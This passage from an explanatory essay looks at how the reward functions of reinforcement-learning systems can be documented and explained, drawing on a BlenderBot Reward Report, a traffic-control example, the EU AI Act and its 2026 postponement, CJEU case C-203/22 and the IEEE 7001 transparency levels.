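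5. **Evaluation** covers how the makers tested the system. Paid testers rated 46.4% of the largest version's answers as knowledgeable, up from 22.9% for the previous chatbot. However, their conversations were only 15 messages long.
6. **System maintenance** covers when the makers will review the system and what has changed. Meta had not said how often it would retrain the chatbot. The report suggests that a public scandal might prompt a review, but Meta had set no such condition. By January 2023, the list of changes was empty.

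An ethics committee could learn a good deal from this report, much of it from what the report leaves out. The second part treats users' votes as a measure of success, but the fourth describes the reward only in terms of safety. The report doesn't show how much helpfulness the system should give up for a little more safety, which is the first thing an ethics reviewer would want to know.

According to the fifth part, users gave the largest version's messages a thumbs-up only about 4% of the time and flagged about 1% as off-topic and another 1% as nonsensical. Perhaps people voted only on exceptionally good or bad answers. If so, the low number of complaints is a poor measure of how often the chatbot was wrong, and a chatbot trained on these votes would learn from an unrepresentative sample.

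An empty list of changes can't show what Gilbert and colleagues consider the most important part of the format. For that, they invented a deployment of a real research system that smooths traffic near a motorway exit by advising self-driving cars. Its reward is

$$r(t) = \lVert v_{\text{des}} \rVert - \lVert v_{\text{des}} - v(t) \rVert - \alpha \sum_i \max\,[h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0]$$

where $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired traffic speed (25 metres per second), $v(t)$ is the actual speed, and $h_i(t)$ is the gap in seconds between car $i$ and the vehicle ahead. The last term penalises gaps shorter than $h_{\max}$, which is one second, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

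The reward subtracts 0.05 points for a car that follows half a second too closely and 1 point for traffic that moves one metre per second too slowly, so the slow traffic counts as much as twenty such cars. Residents of nearby streets might have an opinion on this trade-off, and the formula has no term for effects on those streets.

In this invented history, the system collected less reward on the road than in the simulator. A review found that the simulated road was too short for traffic jams to form properly, so the engineers lengthened it from 500 to 800 metres. Later entries list complaints and new measures to watch. A committee that reads this history learns which assumptions have already failed.

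The Reward Reports project keeps a public collection of reports that anyone can add to, but there is little sign that companies have adopted the format. Large AI developers publish system cards, which cover test results at length but seldom describe the reward. The likely reasons are that a Reward Report takes continual work and requires details that companies treat as secrets. The BlenderBot example also suggests that outsiders can't complete the hardest parts without the makers' full cooperation.

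### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring disclosure of the reward. Makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must write technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex 4* lists what it must contain. This includes what the system is "designed to optimise for", the relevance of its different parameters, and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them.

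The Act doesn't use the words "reward function", but it is hard to see how anyone could answer the first item for a deep RL network without describing its reward function. The meaning of "parameters" is less clear. Explaining the relevance of a million network weights one by one would be pointless, so the useful reading for a reviewer is the number of points attached to each part of the reward. The documentation must also cover trade-offs, but only those the makers made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements, so it might not have to include a decision to value speed over quiet wards.

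This documentation goes to authorities and to the independent bodies that assess products, and the public has no general right to see it. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret and use its output properly. The system must come with instructions that state its purpose, accuracy, known risks and any features that help to explain its output. If an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects a person, Article 86 gives that person the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

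Most of this isn't in force yet. The original deadline for many high-risk systems was August 2026, but the standards that makers were supposed to follow came late. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules:

| Systems | Rules for high-risk systems apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
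| Safety parts of products covered by laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If they are meant for public authorities, their makers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment doesn't change, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But it covers only Annex III systems, and the rules that class those systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, so probably no one could rely on it before then.

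The same European Union amendment affects the hospital robot, because a robot that carries medicine would normally count as machinery. The amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act mostly doesn't apply directly. Machinery law is supposed to impose equivalent requirements on these products "in due course", including those on documentation and transparency. Self-driving cars were already in that part of the annex.

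The amendment also narrows "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant only to improve efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify. The maker decides what a system is intended for, so a company might describe its network as a route planner. If the reward function subtracts 20 points for hitting someone, a regulator would have a good reason to question that description.

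### The right to an explanation that already exists

Since 2018, European data protection law has entitled people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of a poor result in an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know why.

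The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could help to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

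The ruling concerned credit scores but is easy to apply to a deep RL network. Suppose a network decided by itself which emergency callers got an ambulance first, and a caller who had waited for an hour asked why. Sending the caller the reward function would fail the Court's test, just as sending a formula would. A sentence made from reward bars, such as "the other patient's predicted risk outweighed your longer wait", would come much closer to passing.

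It would still be incomplete, because the bars don't show which facts about the caller mattered. To find out, the operator would have to change one fact at a time, such as the caller's age, and see whether the order changed. Object saliency maps are made in a similar way, by removing an object such as a ghost from the screen.

The words "actually applied" also suggest that an explanation has to be faithful as well as clear. The Q-values in a DQN probably meet that standard, since the agent chooses its action by comparing them. A critic's predictions in an actor-critic system might not, because the actor chooses actions without them. No court seems to have considered this difference.

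### Levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard for engineers, is more specific about what each person should get. The final version of the draft that Winfield and colleagues described, it sets a separate transparency scale for each of their five stakeholder groups, from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

The levels for users are closest to the explanations in this field. Level 1 is a manual that describes how the system behaves in typical situations, and level 2 makes the manual interactive. At level 3, the user can ask why the system just did something and get a short answer immediately. At level 4, the user can ask what the system would do in a given situation. Level 5 is a continuous explanation that adapts to what the user needs to know. For accident investigators, the levels lead up to a recorder that logs the system's decisions and the reasons for them.

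A hospital buying a robot could use these levels to set its requirements, such as level 3 for nurses and a recorder for investigators. The standard doesn't set a minimum for everyone, so the hospital would have to decide what its patients and staff need.

Reward explanations could help with most of these duties, though rarely by themselves:

| Duty | Who gets the information | What a reward explanation could provide | What else it would need |
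|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, technical documentation | Authorities and assessors | The reward function, with points, units and reasons, and with shaping kept separate | Tests of what the network actually learned |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The hospital or other organisation using the system | Reward bars that help staff interpret a choice | Evidence that the bars are accurate, and a list of known failures |
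| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision | The main trade-off, in a sentence | An account of what the staff decided and what the system did |
| Data protection law, after C-203/22 | A person subject to an automated decision | The priorities behind the result | The personal data that mattered, and what would have changed the result |
| IEEE 7001, level 3 for users | A nurse | The reasons for preferring one route to another | Wording that a busy person can follow |
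| IEEE 7001, level 4 for users | A nurse | A forecast for a situation that hasn't happened yet | A simulator that the nurse can question |

Reward-based explanations are best suited to the technical documentation. The makers already have the reward function, it specifies what the system optimises for, and an assessor has time to work through the calculations. These explanations are least suited to meeting the rights of individuals, who want to know about their own case and may never have heard of a reward.

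The patient with the walking frame benefits least from these rules. A robot's left turn in a corridor probably isn't the kind of decision that Article 86 or data protection law covers, so the patient has no clear legal right to an explanation. The ethics committee is the patient's best chance of having someone ask, before the robot arrives, why the penalty for a bump is only as large as the reward for two deliveries.
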